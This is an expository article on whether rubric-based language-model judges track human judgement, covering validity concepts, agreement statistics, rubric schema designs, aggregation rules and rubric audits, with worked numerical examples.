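# Do rubric-based language-model evaluators measure human judgement?

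## What rubric-based evaluators are and what validity means

A rubric-based evaluator is a language model that scores text against written criteria. The text, usually written by another language model, may be a summary, a chatbot's reply or an image caption. Researchers call the scoring model a judge, and the criteria, together with their scale, a rubric. Developers use the scores to compare systems, label data and train new models, often instead of paying people to rate the text. This substitution is sound only if the scores track human judgement closely enough for the task. Checking that takes a few statistics and some ideas from measurement theory, the branch of social science that turns abstract qualities into numbers.

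### From human raters to language models

A program can mark a multiple-choice test because each question has one right answer, but an article has many good summaries, and two of them may share few words. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words scores badly. Researchers instead asked readers to judge qualities such as coherence or helpfulness.

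Human raters are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to compare six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. The raters cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same comparisons. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human rater preferred the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two human raters.

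Researchers no longer use GPT-4 as a judge, but they still use other language models to evaluate text. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) hand-annotated a sample of research papers on long-form text generation and found that half used language-model judges. Of those, a fifth scored some qualities using only a language-model judge, with no human raters. The share of long-form papers with any human evaluation has been falling because the number of long-form papers has grown faster than the number of human studies.

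### What a rubric adds

The simplest way to use a judge is to ask it for a mark out of ten. Zheng and colleagues did roughly this in one of their set-ups, and they listed as a limitation that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. Someone who sees a 6 cannot tell why the answer lost four points, or whether a 6 from a different judge would indicate the same quality.

A rubric states what a score is meant to measure. The word comes from education, where it means a marking guide. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, split into units that an evaluator can check independently and reproducibly. The prompt below adapts a three-level fluency scale that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces from earlier work.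 The summary in the prompt is made up.

> Rate the summary below for fluency: grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure.
>
> 1 = The text has many errors and is hard to follow or sounds unnatural.
> 2 = The text has some errors that make it harder to read, but the main points are clear.
> 3 = The text has few or no errors and is easy to read.
>
> Summary: "The council have vote on Tuesday for closing the bridge, repairs will takes six weeks."
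>
> Give a score and explain it in one sentence.

A typical output would be: "Score: 2. Several grammatical errors disturb the reading, but the decision and the length of the repairs are clear."

The criterion here is fluency, the one quality that this part of the rubric covers. The descriptions of levels 1, 2 and 3 are anchors, which tie each number to something a reader can look for. A person who disagrees with the score of 2 can then point to the description that the judge misapplied. The prompt doesn't cover whether the council really voted to close the bridge. Checking that would require a separate criterion, and the judge would need the article.

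Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. Holistic scoring gives one overall mark, and analytic scoring gives a separate mark for each criterion. Chen and colleagues add an "atomic" form, in which each criterion is a yes-or-no question. Zhu (2026) used atomic rubrics in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, marked short science answers against ten-claim checklists, giving a YES or NO for each claim.

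There is no standard list of criteria. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) counted 918 distinct terms for the criteria used with model judges and 1,050 for those used with human raters in text-generation papers at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Many of these must be near-synonyms. But two papers that both report "coherence" may have asked for different qualities to be assessed, and a model judge may assess something else. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which models scored by their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

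### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated runs, raters or conditions that shouldn't affect them. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of some quality, for a given use. That quality, such as fluency, is called the construct. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error makes scores unreliable, while systematic error, or bias, makes them invalid.

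Reliability is easier to test than validity because it needs no human ratings. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette* (2025), ran the same prompts several times and found low agreement between a judge's own ratings. Newer results look better, at least for choices between two answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes, in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), tested judges at temperature 0, which minimizes random variation in a model's output. On MT-Bench, the judges' self-consistency ranged from 0.888 to 0.992, where 1 is perfect.

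A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 for consistency, the top of that range, but had the worst position bias of the 21 judges in the study. Norman and colleagues showed every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would favour the first position half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half. Repeating the test could not reveal this bias because Qwen made the same mistake on every run.

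Reliability figures have a further trap, which Zhu demonstrated with the science answers. KR-20 is a coefficient from educational testing that rises when answers which satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others too. Computed on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, it came to 0.522. Computed on the correct verdicts, which Zhu knew because the answers were constructed for the purpose, it came to 0.523. A marker who never errs would have received the same apparently mediocre reliability as the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. (The word itself is also unsettled. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats accuracy against human labels as one component of "reliability", where most measurement theorists would speak of validity.)

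Evidence for validity comes in several kinds, and four of them matter most for judges.

Content validity is the degree to which a rubric covers the qualities that matter for the task. A rubric for summaries of hospital records that has criteria for fluency and coherence, but none for whether the drug doses are right, leaves out most of what makes such a summary good. Someone who knows the field has to read the rubric to find such gaps, but doesn't need statistics.

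Convergent validity means that scores correlate with another accepted measure of the same construct. For example, if people rate the coherence of 100 summaries and the judge's coherence scores correlate with their ratings, that is evidence of convergent validity. The human label or average rating used in such a comparison is called the human reference.

To test criterion validity, researchers compare the evaluator's scores with an outcome outside the rating exercise. A help desk, for example, might check whether customers who receive replies with high helpfulness scores are less likely to write in again about the same problem. Chehbouni and colleagues call this predictive validity.

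Discriminant validity is evidence that scores for different criteria measure different things. A summary with perfect grammar and one invented fact should score lower on factual consistency but not on fluency. If both scores drop, they may both reflect a general impression of the summary.

Early studies of judges relied almost entirely on convergent evidence. Chehbouni and colleagues think this is not enough, mainly because the human ratings used for comparison are often weak. Researchers define criteria loosely or not at all and give raters vague instructions, and the raters disagree. Their example is SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings that many judge studies use as a benchmark. The original raters saw five summaries side by side and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Three later papers tested judges on this data with different prompts. One used a scale of 1 to 3, one used both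 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and one didn't define fluency. Each could report a correlation with "human fluency ratings", but none had asked the judge the same question under the same conditions as the raters.

### Why validity belongs to a use

In measurement theory, validity is a property of an interpretation of scores, and it depends on context and comes in degrees. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* therefore rejects calling a model "a valid judge". The fluency scores from the prompt above might serve well for deciding which of two summarisers writes cleaner English, but they would be no basis for deciding whether a doctor can rely on a summary.

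*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by an overlapping team, draws a similar contrast between summaries that inform healthcare decisions and summaries that serve as book reviews on a forum. It also criticises researchers for often treating someone else's study as permanent validation of a judge. Norman and colleagues' data give this criticism some support. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, but 20th on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. Within medicine alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies whose correlations between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. The judges, rubrics and texts all differed, so the spread cannot be attributed to any one of them, but it makes the general claim that judges correlate with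 experts nearly uninformative.

The evidence does not support the strictest version of this argument, that every new use needs a new human study. Such a requirement would remove much of the reason for having a judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, second and first on Norman and colleagues' three benchmarks, so some judges' performance does carry over, at least between tests that all ask for the better of two answers. *LLJ Cards* also accepts that moderate agreement can be good enough when it suits the intended use. Users need some evidence from texts and decisions like their own, and more of it where a wrong score does more harm.

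### Correlation and agreement

Most of that evidence is reported as one of six statistics. Three are correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure whether two sets of scores move together.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when one set is plotted against the other. Spearman's correlation does the same after replacing each score by its rank, so only the order counts. Kendall's tau also concerns order, and works through the items two at a time. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same item higher and discordant if they put different items higher. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ items and no ties,

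$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Nine items make 36 pairs. If two raters order 34 of them the same way and 2 the opposite way, tau is (34 − 2)/36, or 0.889. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties, which are frequent on short rating scales.

Two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if the raters never give the same score. If a judge marks every summary exactly one point lower than people do, all three correlations equal 1. This error is harmless when the judge is used to pick the best of ten drafts, but serious when every draft that scores below 3 is rejected.

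Agreement statistics count matching labels, and the better ones allow for luck. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Say two raters each call 80 of 100 texts good, and they agree on 80 texts. They then both say "good" on 70, both say "bad" on 10, and split on the remaining 20. Two people who handed out the same labels at random would agree on "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and on "bad" with probability 0.2 × 0.2, which adds up to 0.68. So kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Had each rater called half the texts good, chance agreement would be 0.50 and the same 80% would give a kappa of 0.60.

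Plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same size of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa suits rating scales better because it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two raters, with missing ratings, and with labels as well as scales. For both kappa and alpha, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

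Which language-model judges pass depends on the statistic used. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a second test, which used kappa to compare their agreement with human raters to the agreement among the human raters.

The largest set of chance-corrected results comes from Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgements from their 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label in 79% to 85% of cases. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were between 0.38 and 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with raw agreement of 84.9%.

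Chance agreement explains only a small part of the drop from raw agreement to kappa that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. Their MT-Bench data have three labels (first answer better, second better, tie) in roughly equal shares, so chance agreement is about one third. Raw agreement of 0.85 would then give a kappa of 0.775, a fall of under 8 points. The rest of the drop probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. Older results from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this. GPT-4's agreement with people was 85% without ties and 66% with them, and 66% against a chance level of one third gives a kappa of 0.49, close to that of the 2026 judges. On those numbers, ties and chance each account for about half of the gap. The low kappas still describe how judges do when ties are included, but they do not show that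 33 to 41 points of the familiar "85% agreement" were luck.

### Single texts and whole systems

A judge can be compared with people at two levels. Suppose $m$ systems each write a text for $n$ inputs, with judge scores $X$ and human scores $Y$. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out the usual formulas, with $\mathcal{C}$ standing for any of the correlations above:

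$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{C}(X_i, Y_i) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{system}} = \mathcal{C}(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

The item-level figure is the correlation between evaluator and human scores across the $m$ texts written for the same input, averaged over inputs. The system-level figure is the correlation across the $m$ systems after averaging each system's scores over all inputs. Some studies instead pool all texts into one list or compare a single system's texts across inputs, and "item-level" may refer to any of these groupings. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) found that different correlation measures ranked automatic metrics differently, and that changing the grouping made the rankings diverge further.

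System-level figures are usually higher, because averaging cancels random error. If a judge sides with the better of two systems only 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 121 verdicts will favour the better system about 99 times in 100.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both levels on the same 4,000 comparisons between nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. One judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a kappa of 0.302 with the individual votes, but its ranking of the nine systems had a tau of 0.889 with the human ranking. The kappa is low partly because each human label was a single user's vote and because the judges could declare ties, while the votes included none. Even so, the judge was far better at ranking systems than at predicting votes.

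Averaging does not reduce errors that are all in the same direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.052 and a tau of 0.167, and it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did. For 16 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, samples of up to 100 of its verdicts did not reliably recover that preference. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough for 22 of the 23 pairs. Before collecting the data, Han and Kim predicted that the median tau across their five judges would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.667.

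A judge can also achieve a high system-level correlation without judging well. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on judges that assess search results, points out that adding systems of widely differing quality raises the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best few apart, which are often the ones a developer cares about. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the researchers kept an initial set of 256 human judgements and labelled every remaining document irrelevant without looking at it. Agreement with people on single documents was worse than chance (alpha of −0.34), but the resulting ranking of search systems still correlated with the human one at 0.70.

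## How evaluation criteria are written as a schema

A schema is the full specification that a developer gives to a judge. The fluency scale in the previous section is a very small one. Schemas usually have more criteria, more inputs and a rule for combining several scores into one. Each part is a decision about what people want from a text, even when the developer thinks of it as a formatting detail. The table shows the parts of a made-up schema for news summaries.

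| Part | Example | What it decides about human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | "Rate this summary for someone who has not read the article" | Whose needs count |
| Criteria | Factual consistency, relevance, coherence, fluency | Which qualities count at all |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | How small a difference is worth recording |
| Anchors | "2 = one error changes a main point" | How much of a fault readers will tolerate |
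| Inputs | The article and the summary | What the judge may hold the text to |
| Output format | A reason, then a score, or "cannot assess" | Whether people can check a score, and whether the judge must always give one |
| Weights | Half the total for factual consistency | How much of one quality people would give up for another |
| Aggregation rule | Weighted sum | Whether a strength can make up for a failure |

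The judge's inputs are easy to overlook. Without the article, the judge can only score a summary's consistency by how plausible it sounds. If the developer adds a human-written reference summary, the judge may mark down a good summary that includes different facts.

### One prompt, several scores

*LLM-EVAL* (Lin and Chen, 2023) scores replies in open-ended conversation by putting the whole schema into one prompt. The prompt contains the dialogue so far, the reply and, where one exists, a human-written reference reply. It also contains a template in JSON, a notation that programs can read, with slots for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance. The judge, which was Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in most of their experiments, fills in all four slots at once, so each reply takes one call to the model instead of four.

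In the paper's illustration, one speaker mentions that their cat likes cream, and the other warns against giving it too much. The first replies, "Don't worry, I only give a little bit as a treat." On a scale of 0 to 5, the reply gets 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. A reader could object to the relevance score because the reply answers the warning directly, but the schema has no definition of relevance to settle the question. Content, likewise, is described only as a "content score" with a range. Without definitions or anchors, the judge has to decide what every number means. Using a finer scale, from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 5, barely changed the average correlation with human ratings.

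### Generated steps and weighted probabilities

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate prompt for each criterion. The prompt begins with the task and a definition of the criterion. The model then writes a list of evaluation steps, which is added to the prompt. The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score.

For coherence, the model wrote three steps for the judge: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. These steps are sensible, but they change the criterion by adding coverage of key points. The definition asks for a well-organised text that builds from sentence to sentence. SummEval, one of the benchmarks Liu and colleagues used, scores the choice of important content separately, as relevance. A developer who lets a model write the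 steps should check them against the definition.

Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with the scores themselves. One number, often 3, dominated, and judges gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. Their solution uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. If the allowed scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the model gives score $s_i$ the probability $p(s_i)$, the final score is

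$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two summaries is 3, with a probability of 0.60. For the first summary, the probabilities of 1, 2, 4 and 5 are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.03, so the weighted score is 0.02 + 0.20 + 1.80 + 1.00 + 0.15 = 3.17. For the second, they are 0.05, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and the weighted score is 2.76. The two summaries would tie if each received its most likely score, but weighting ranks the first higher because the judge gave it a higher probability of a 4.

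GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and used the share of runs that produced each score. The formula treats the levels as evenly spaced, which raters may not do. It also hides disagreement, because a judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 produces the same 3.0 as one that puts it all on 3. Researchers still use the formula, including in *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026), whose judge otherwise works quite differently.

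### A description for every level

G-Eval's prompt for coherence defines the criterion but labels only the ends of the scale, with 1 as the lowest score and 5 as the highest. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) includes a description for every score. One of its examples of a custom criterion is whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. Level 1 might describe a message full of slang, and level 3 a polite message with a few casual phrases. The judge also receives a reference answer that deserves a 5, and it writes feedback before it gives the score.

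Kim and colleagues used this format to train a judge of their own, because GPT-4 was expensive and its owner could change it without notice. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, and for each instruction it wrote five responses with feedback, one for each score level. The team used these 100,000 examples to train Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. On 45 custom rubrics, Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

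The anchors came only partly from people. Prometheus learned to recognise a response that scores 3 from examples GPT-4 wrote when told to produce one. Results from RubriX, a 2026 judge, show why this matters. RubriX generates no text; it turns the response and each level description into vectors and picks the closest match. On rubrics absent from its training data, it chose the right level 75.4% of the time, against 49.8% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from. Over nine-tenths of those test items came from model-generated data, most of it Kim and colleagues' own collection. On each of eight sets with human labels, either Qwen3-8B or a commercial judge called Jev was more accurate than RubriX.

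Anchors can also contain rules. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, uses cumulative levels, so a conversation earns a 4 only if it also meets every requirement for a 3. Each of its rubrics lists failures that force a score of 1, however good the rest of the conversation is.

### Checklists

A developer can break a criterion into yes-or-no questions instead of describing five levels. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this in three stages. In the first, people divide each criterion into smaller qualities, such as grammar and completeness for fluency. Lee and colleagues did not leave this step to models because models tended to confuse criteria, for instance coherence with fluency.

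People then write seed questions, and GPT-4o adds more. It might use "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" to produce a narrower question about the spelling of names, or a new one about sentence fragments. GPT-4o also filters the list, keeping a question only if "yes" means higher quality, the question fits the criterion's definition, and no other question covers it.

In the last stage, the judge answers every question, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. A text that passes 15 of 20 questions gets 0.75, and anyone who doubts the score can look up the five it failed.

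The main gain was in agreement between judges. Across 12 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, Krippendorff's alpha on SummEval rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 with checklists. Lee and colleagues report that the change to two possible answers does not fully explain the rise. A checklist score is still a different measure from a rating, even when people apply the checklist. When three people scored 20 summaries this way, their scores correlated at 0.69 with SummEval's original ratings.

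Yes-or-no questions work less well on long texts. If the first half of a report is clear and the second half is muddled, neither answer to "Is the message clear?" is right. Another weakness is that when every question counts equally, a small punctuation error can lower the score as much as a wrong fact. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software package that implements ten published ways of generating checklists, therefore supports both weighted and unweighted scoring.

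### Points for a single question

The designs described so far reuse one rubric for many texts, but some benchmarks have a separate rubric for every question, which allows criteria as specific as "tells the user to call an ambulance". The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes its scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for harmful or false content. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total positive points available. Negative scores are raised to 0.

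A rubric for a user who reports chest pain might have three criteria: urges an immediate emergency call (+10), asks how long the pain has lasted (+5), and suggests waiting until morning (−8). A reply that urges the call but adds that waiting is also fine gets (10 − 8)/15, or 0.13. A reply that only suggests waiting would get −8/15, but the rule raises negative scores to 0. An empty reply also gets 0, so the score is the same for useless and dangerous replies. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) keeps negative totals for this kind of rubric.

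Negative criteria are easy to misread, because the judge must answer "met" when the reply does the bad thing the criterion describes. The HealthBench prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, explains this over several lines. Under the same prompt, a reply must satisfy every part of a multi-part criterion, but it does not have to mention every item in a list of examples.

HealthBench gives its judge one criterion per call, while the *LLM Council* study sends all of a task's 16 to 77 criteria in a single request. Separate calls should reduce the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score, but they cost more. Evidence on this choice is limited. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pilot experiment and found no noticeable difference, so they grouped their questions.

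Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, offer a common framework for most of these choices. A rubric in their software can mix yes-or-no criteria, ordered scales and unordered categories. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which may be negative, and the judge's verdict gives it a value $v_i$: 1 if the text meets the criterion, 0 if it does not, and a preset number between 0 and 1 for each level of a scale. For any rubric with at least one positive weight,

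$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)\right)$$

This rule extends HealthBench's to scales. If all weights are equal and every criterion is a yes-or-no question, the score is the share of "yes" answers, as in CheckEval. By default, each criterion is judged in a separate call, and several judges can vote on it.

The judge may also return "cannot assess" for a criterion, and the developer has to decide how to score that. Say three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a text meets the first, fails the third and leaves the second impossible to assess. If the developer skips the second criterion, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. Counting it as zero gives 5/10, or 0.50. With a pass mark of 0.6, the text would pass only if the criterion were skipped.

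Rao and Callison-Burch tested a mix of criterion types on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, the judge matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, it matched exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85% to 93%. These results suggest that developers who use scales should not rely on one-level differences. They can't show that yes-or-no criteria are more reliable in general, because the test included only one.

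### How the aggregation rule picks the winner

Once the judge has scored each criterion, the aggregation rule can decide which text wins. For example, if one summary of an article is beautifully written but gets a main fact wrong, and another is accurate but a little clumsy, the winner can depend on how the rule weighs accuracy against style.

| | Factual consistency | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
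|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Summary B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 3.75 | A |
| Weighted sum (weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 3.30 | 4.20 | B |
| Share of criteria passed, pass mark 4 | 75% | 50% | A |
| Share of criteria passed, pass mark 3 | 75% | 100% | B |
| Mean, but factual consistency below 3 forces a 1 | 1.00 | 3.75 | B |
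| Pareto dominance | – | – | Neither |

The mean gives factual consistency a weight of 25%, so two points of fluency and two of coherence outweigh three points of factual consistency. If factual consistency instead has a weight of $w$ and the other three criteria share the rest equally, B wins when $w$ exceeds 4/13, or about 31%. The share of criteria passed depends on the pass mark, which developers may have chosen for other reasons. The forced score of 1, borrowed from *PatientAgentBench*, prevents any strength from making up for a serious error.

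One text Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This comparison needs no weights, and the dominant text also scores higher under any weighted sum with positive weights. But often neither text dominates. With four unrelated criteria and no ties, one text dominates the other only one time in eight, and with ten criteria, one time in 512. Real criteria are usually correlated, so dominance is more common in practice.

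Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges whose probabilities serve as scores when developers train a model on a rubric. Suppose a judge's score rises from 0.05 to 0.95 when a text meets one criterion, but only from 0.40 to 0.60 when it meets another. Both scores distinguish texts that meet the criterion from texts that don't, but in a plain sum the first criterion counts four and a half times as much. One remedy is to rank the texts on each criterion and combine the rankings instead of the scores.

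Researchers disagree about how much weights matter. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets weights by having a language model decide which criterion in each pair is more important, which takes 190 comparisons for twenty criteria. This improved accuracy at predicting human preferences by up to 5.79% over uniform weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, changed only how the verdicts were combined, and found a gain of at most 0.27 percentage points with one of its rubric generators. It concluded that the design of the criteria matters more than how verdicts are combined.

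The two results are compatible. *From Structure to Validity* tested refinements to weights, since even its simplest rule gave each criterion an importance score from 1 to 5, whereas *Not All Criteria Matter* compared weights with none. Rough weights therefore seem useful, though refining them may add little. A third option is to use human ratings to learn how to combine the criteria, as the 2024 method LLM-Rubric does.

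### Where the criteria come from

Chen and colleagues sort criteria by whether they are based on the requirements of the task, the behaviour of models, or outside knowledge such as professional standards. People can take part in the process in different ways.

The most direct way to produce criteria is to have experts write them. Rao and Callison-Burch used ResearcherBench, for which AI researchers wrote 931 weighted criteria covering 65 research questions, about 14 per question. Such criteria reflect real knowledge of the field, but experts have to write new ones for every question.

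Another way to write criteria is to reuse instructions that human annotators have already followed. Liu and colleagues took their definition of coherence from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation contests run by a US standards agency. Lee and colleagues took the components of fluency from the SummEval paper. The judge and the human raters then work from similar definitions, but any gaps in the old guidelines carry over.

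The third way is to infer criteria from people's preferences. Many datasets record which of two responses a person preferred, but not why. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) infers criteria from such pairs. A model reads each pair and names 5 to 15 qualities on which the responses differ, which become candidate criteria. Software groups similar candidates, and a model rewrites each group as one criterion. Two candidates should merge only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. On UltraFeedback, one of four preference datasets in the study, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711. Forty of these each combined at least ten of the original candidates, and 20 made the final rubric.

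Responses often differ in some quality, but people may not prefer the one that has more of it. For example, responses often differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. Roy and colleagues therefore added a selection step that drops any criterion on which the preferred response does not usually score higher.

### Auditing a rubric

Roy and colleagues treat the judge and the rubric together as the measuring instrument, since the same model with a different rubric gives different scores. Their audit has four parts:

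- **Structure.** Three models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, can be checked from the available text, has concrete conditions for high and low scores, and makes clear when it applies.
- **Reliability.** The audit measures whether different judges agree, whether the same judge picks the same winner again, and whether scores survive a rewording of the rubric.
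- **Preference fit.** The main test is how often a judge with the rubric picks the response that people preferred. The audit also counts how many criteria apply to a typical prompt and how many distinct qualities they measure.
- **Resistance to misleading responses.** Some responses match a criterion's wording but violate its purpose. The audit records how often they still get a high score.

The study compared PReMISE with five earlier methods. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ also learn from preferences, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task. The table gives averages over the four datasets. It includes three versions of the PReMISE rubric, which are the one first inferred, the one after the selection step, and the one after a model rewrote the criteria to resist misleading responses.

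| Rubric | Structure (of 5) | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Winner changes on rerun | Human preference predicted | Violations scored high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 37.8% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 13.9% | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 25.9% | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 34.6% | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 28.1% | 68.2% | 33.0% |
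| PReMISE, as inferred | 4.21 | 0.531 | 26.3% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 3.83 | 0.499 | 24.1% | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, after rewriting | 4.39 | 0.519 | 27.4% | 64.9% | 36.0% |

No rubric has the best result in every column. High agreement between judges doesn't reliably predict good results in the other columns. Inverse CAI, for example, has the second-highest agreement but the worst result in the last column. The two improvements to PReMISE come from different versions. Selection raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% but left most of the weakness to misleading responses, while rewriting reduced that weakness without improving accuracy.

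The accuracy figures are close together. Auto-Rubric's is the highest, although on average fewer than one of its 20 criteria was relevant to a given UltraFeedback prompt. Much of the accuracy probably comes from the judge model's own ability to assess quality, whichever rubric it uses. For Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges in the accuracy test, accuracy was lower with the PReMISE rubric after selection than with no rubric.

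Models also ran nearly every step of the audit. When Roy and colleagues checked the last test against human annotators, a majority confirmed 72.7% of the violations the model had flagged, so the rates in that column are approximate.

### Criteria that change during grading

The case for explicit criteria is that people can read and correct them. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge using it might reward a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy for electronics is 30 days. The developer can then add a rule to the rubric that caps the score of any reply that contradicts the policy. Judges' written explanations are less useful as evidence because, as Rao and Callison-Burch caution, a model may produce them after the fact.

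All this assumes that people know their criteria before they start, but Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that they often do not. In the study, nine professionals who build software with language models evaluated 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 proposes criteria and writes tests for them while the user marks outputs good or bad.

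Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

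The same words also meant different things to different people. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags. One wanted the tool to ignore any name that appeared as a hashtag, so "#Nike" should produce nothing. Another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same test, which checked for the symbol and suited only the second participant. At the end, participants rated how well the tests matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings ranged from 1 to 6.

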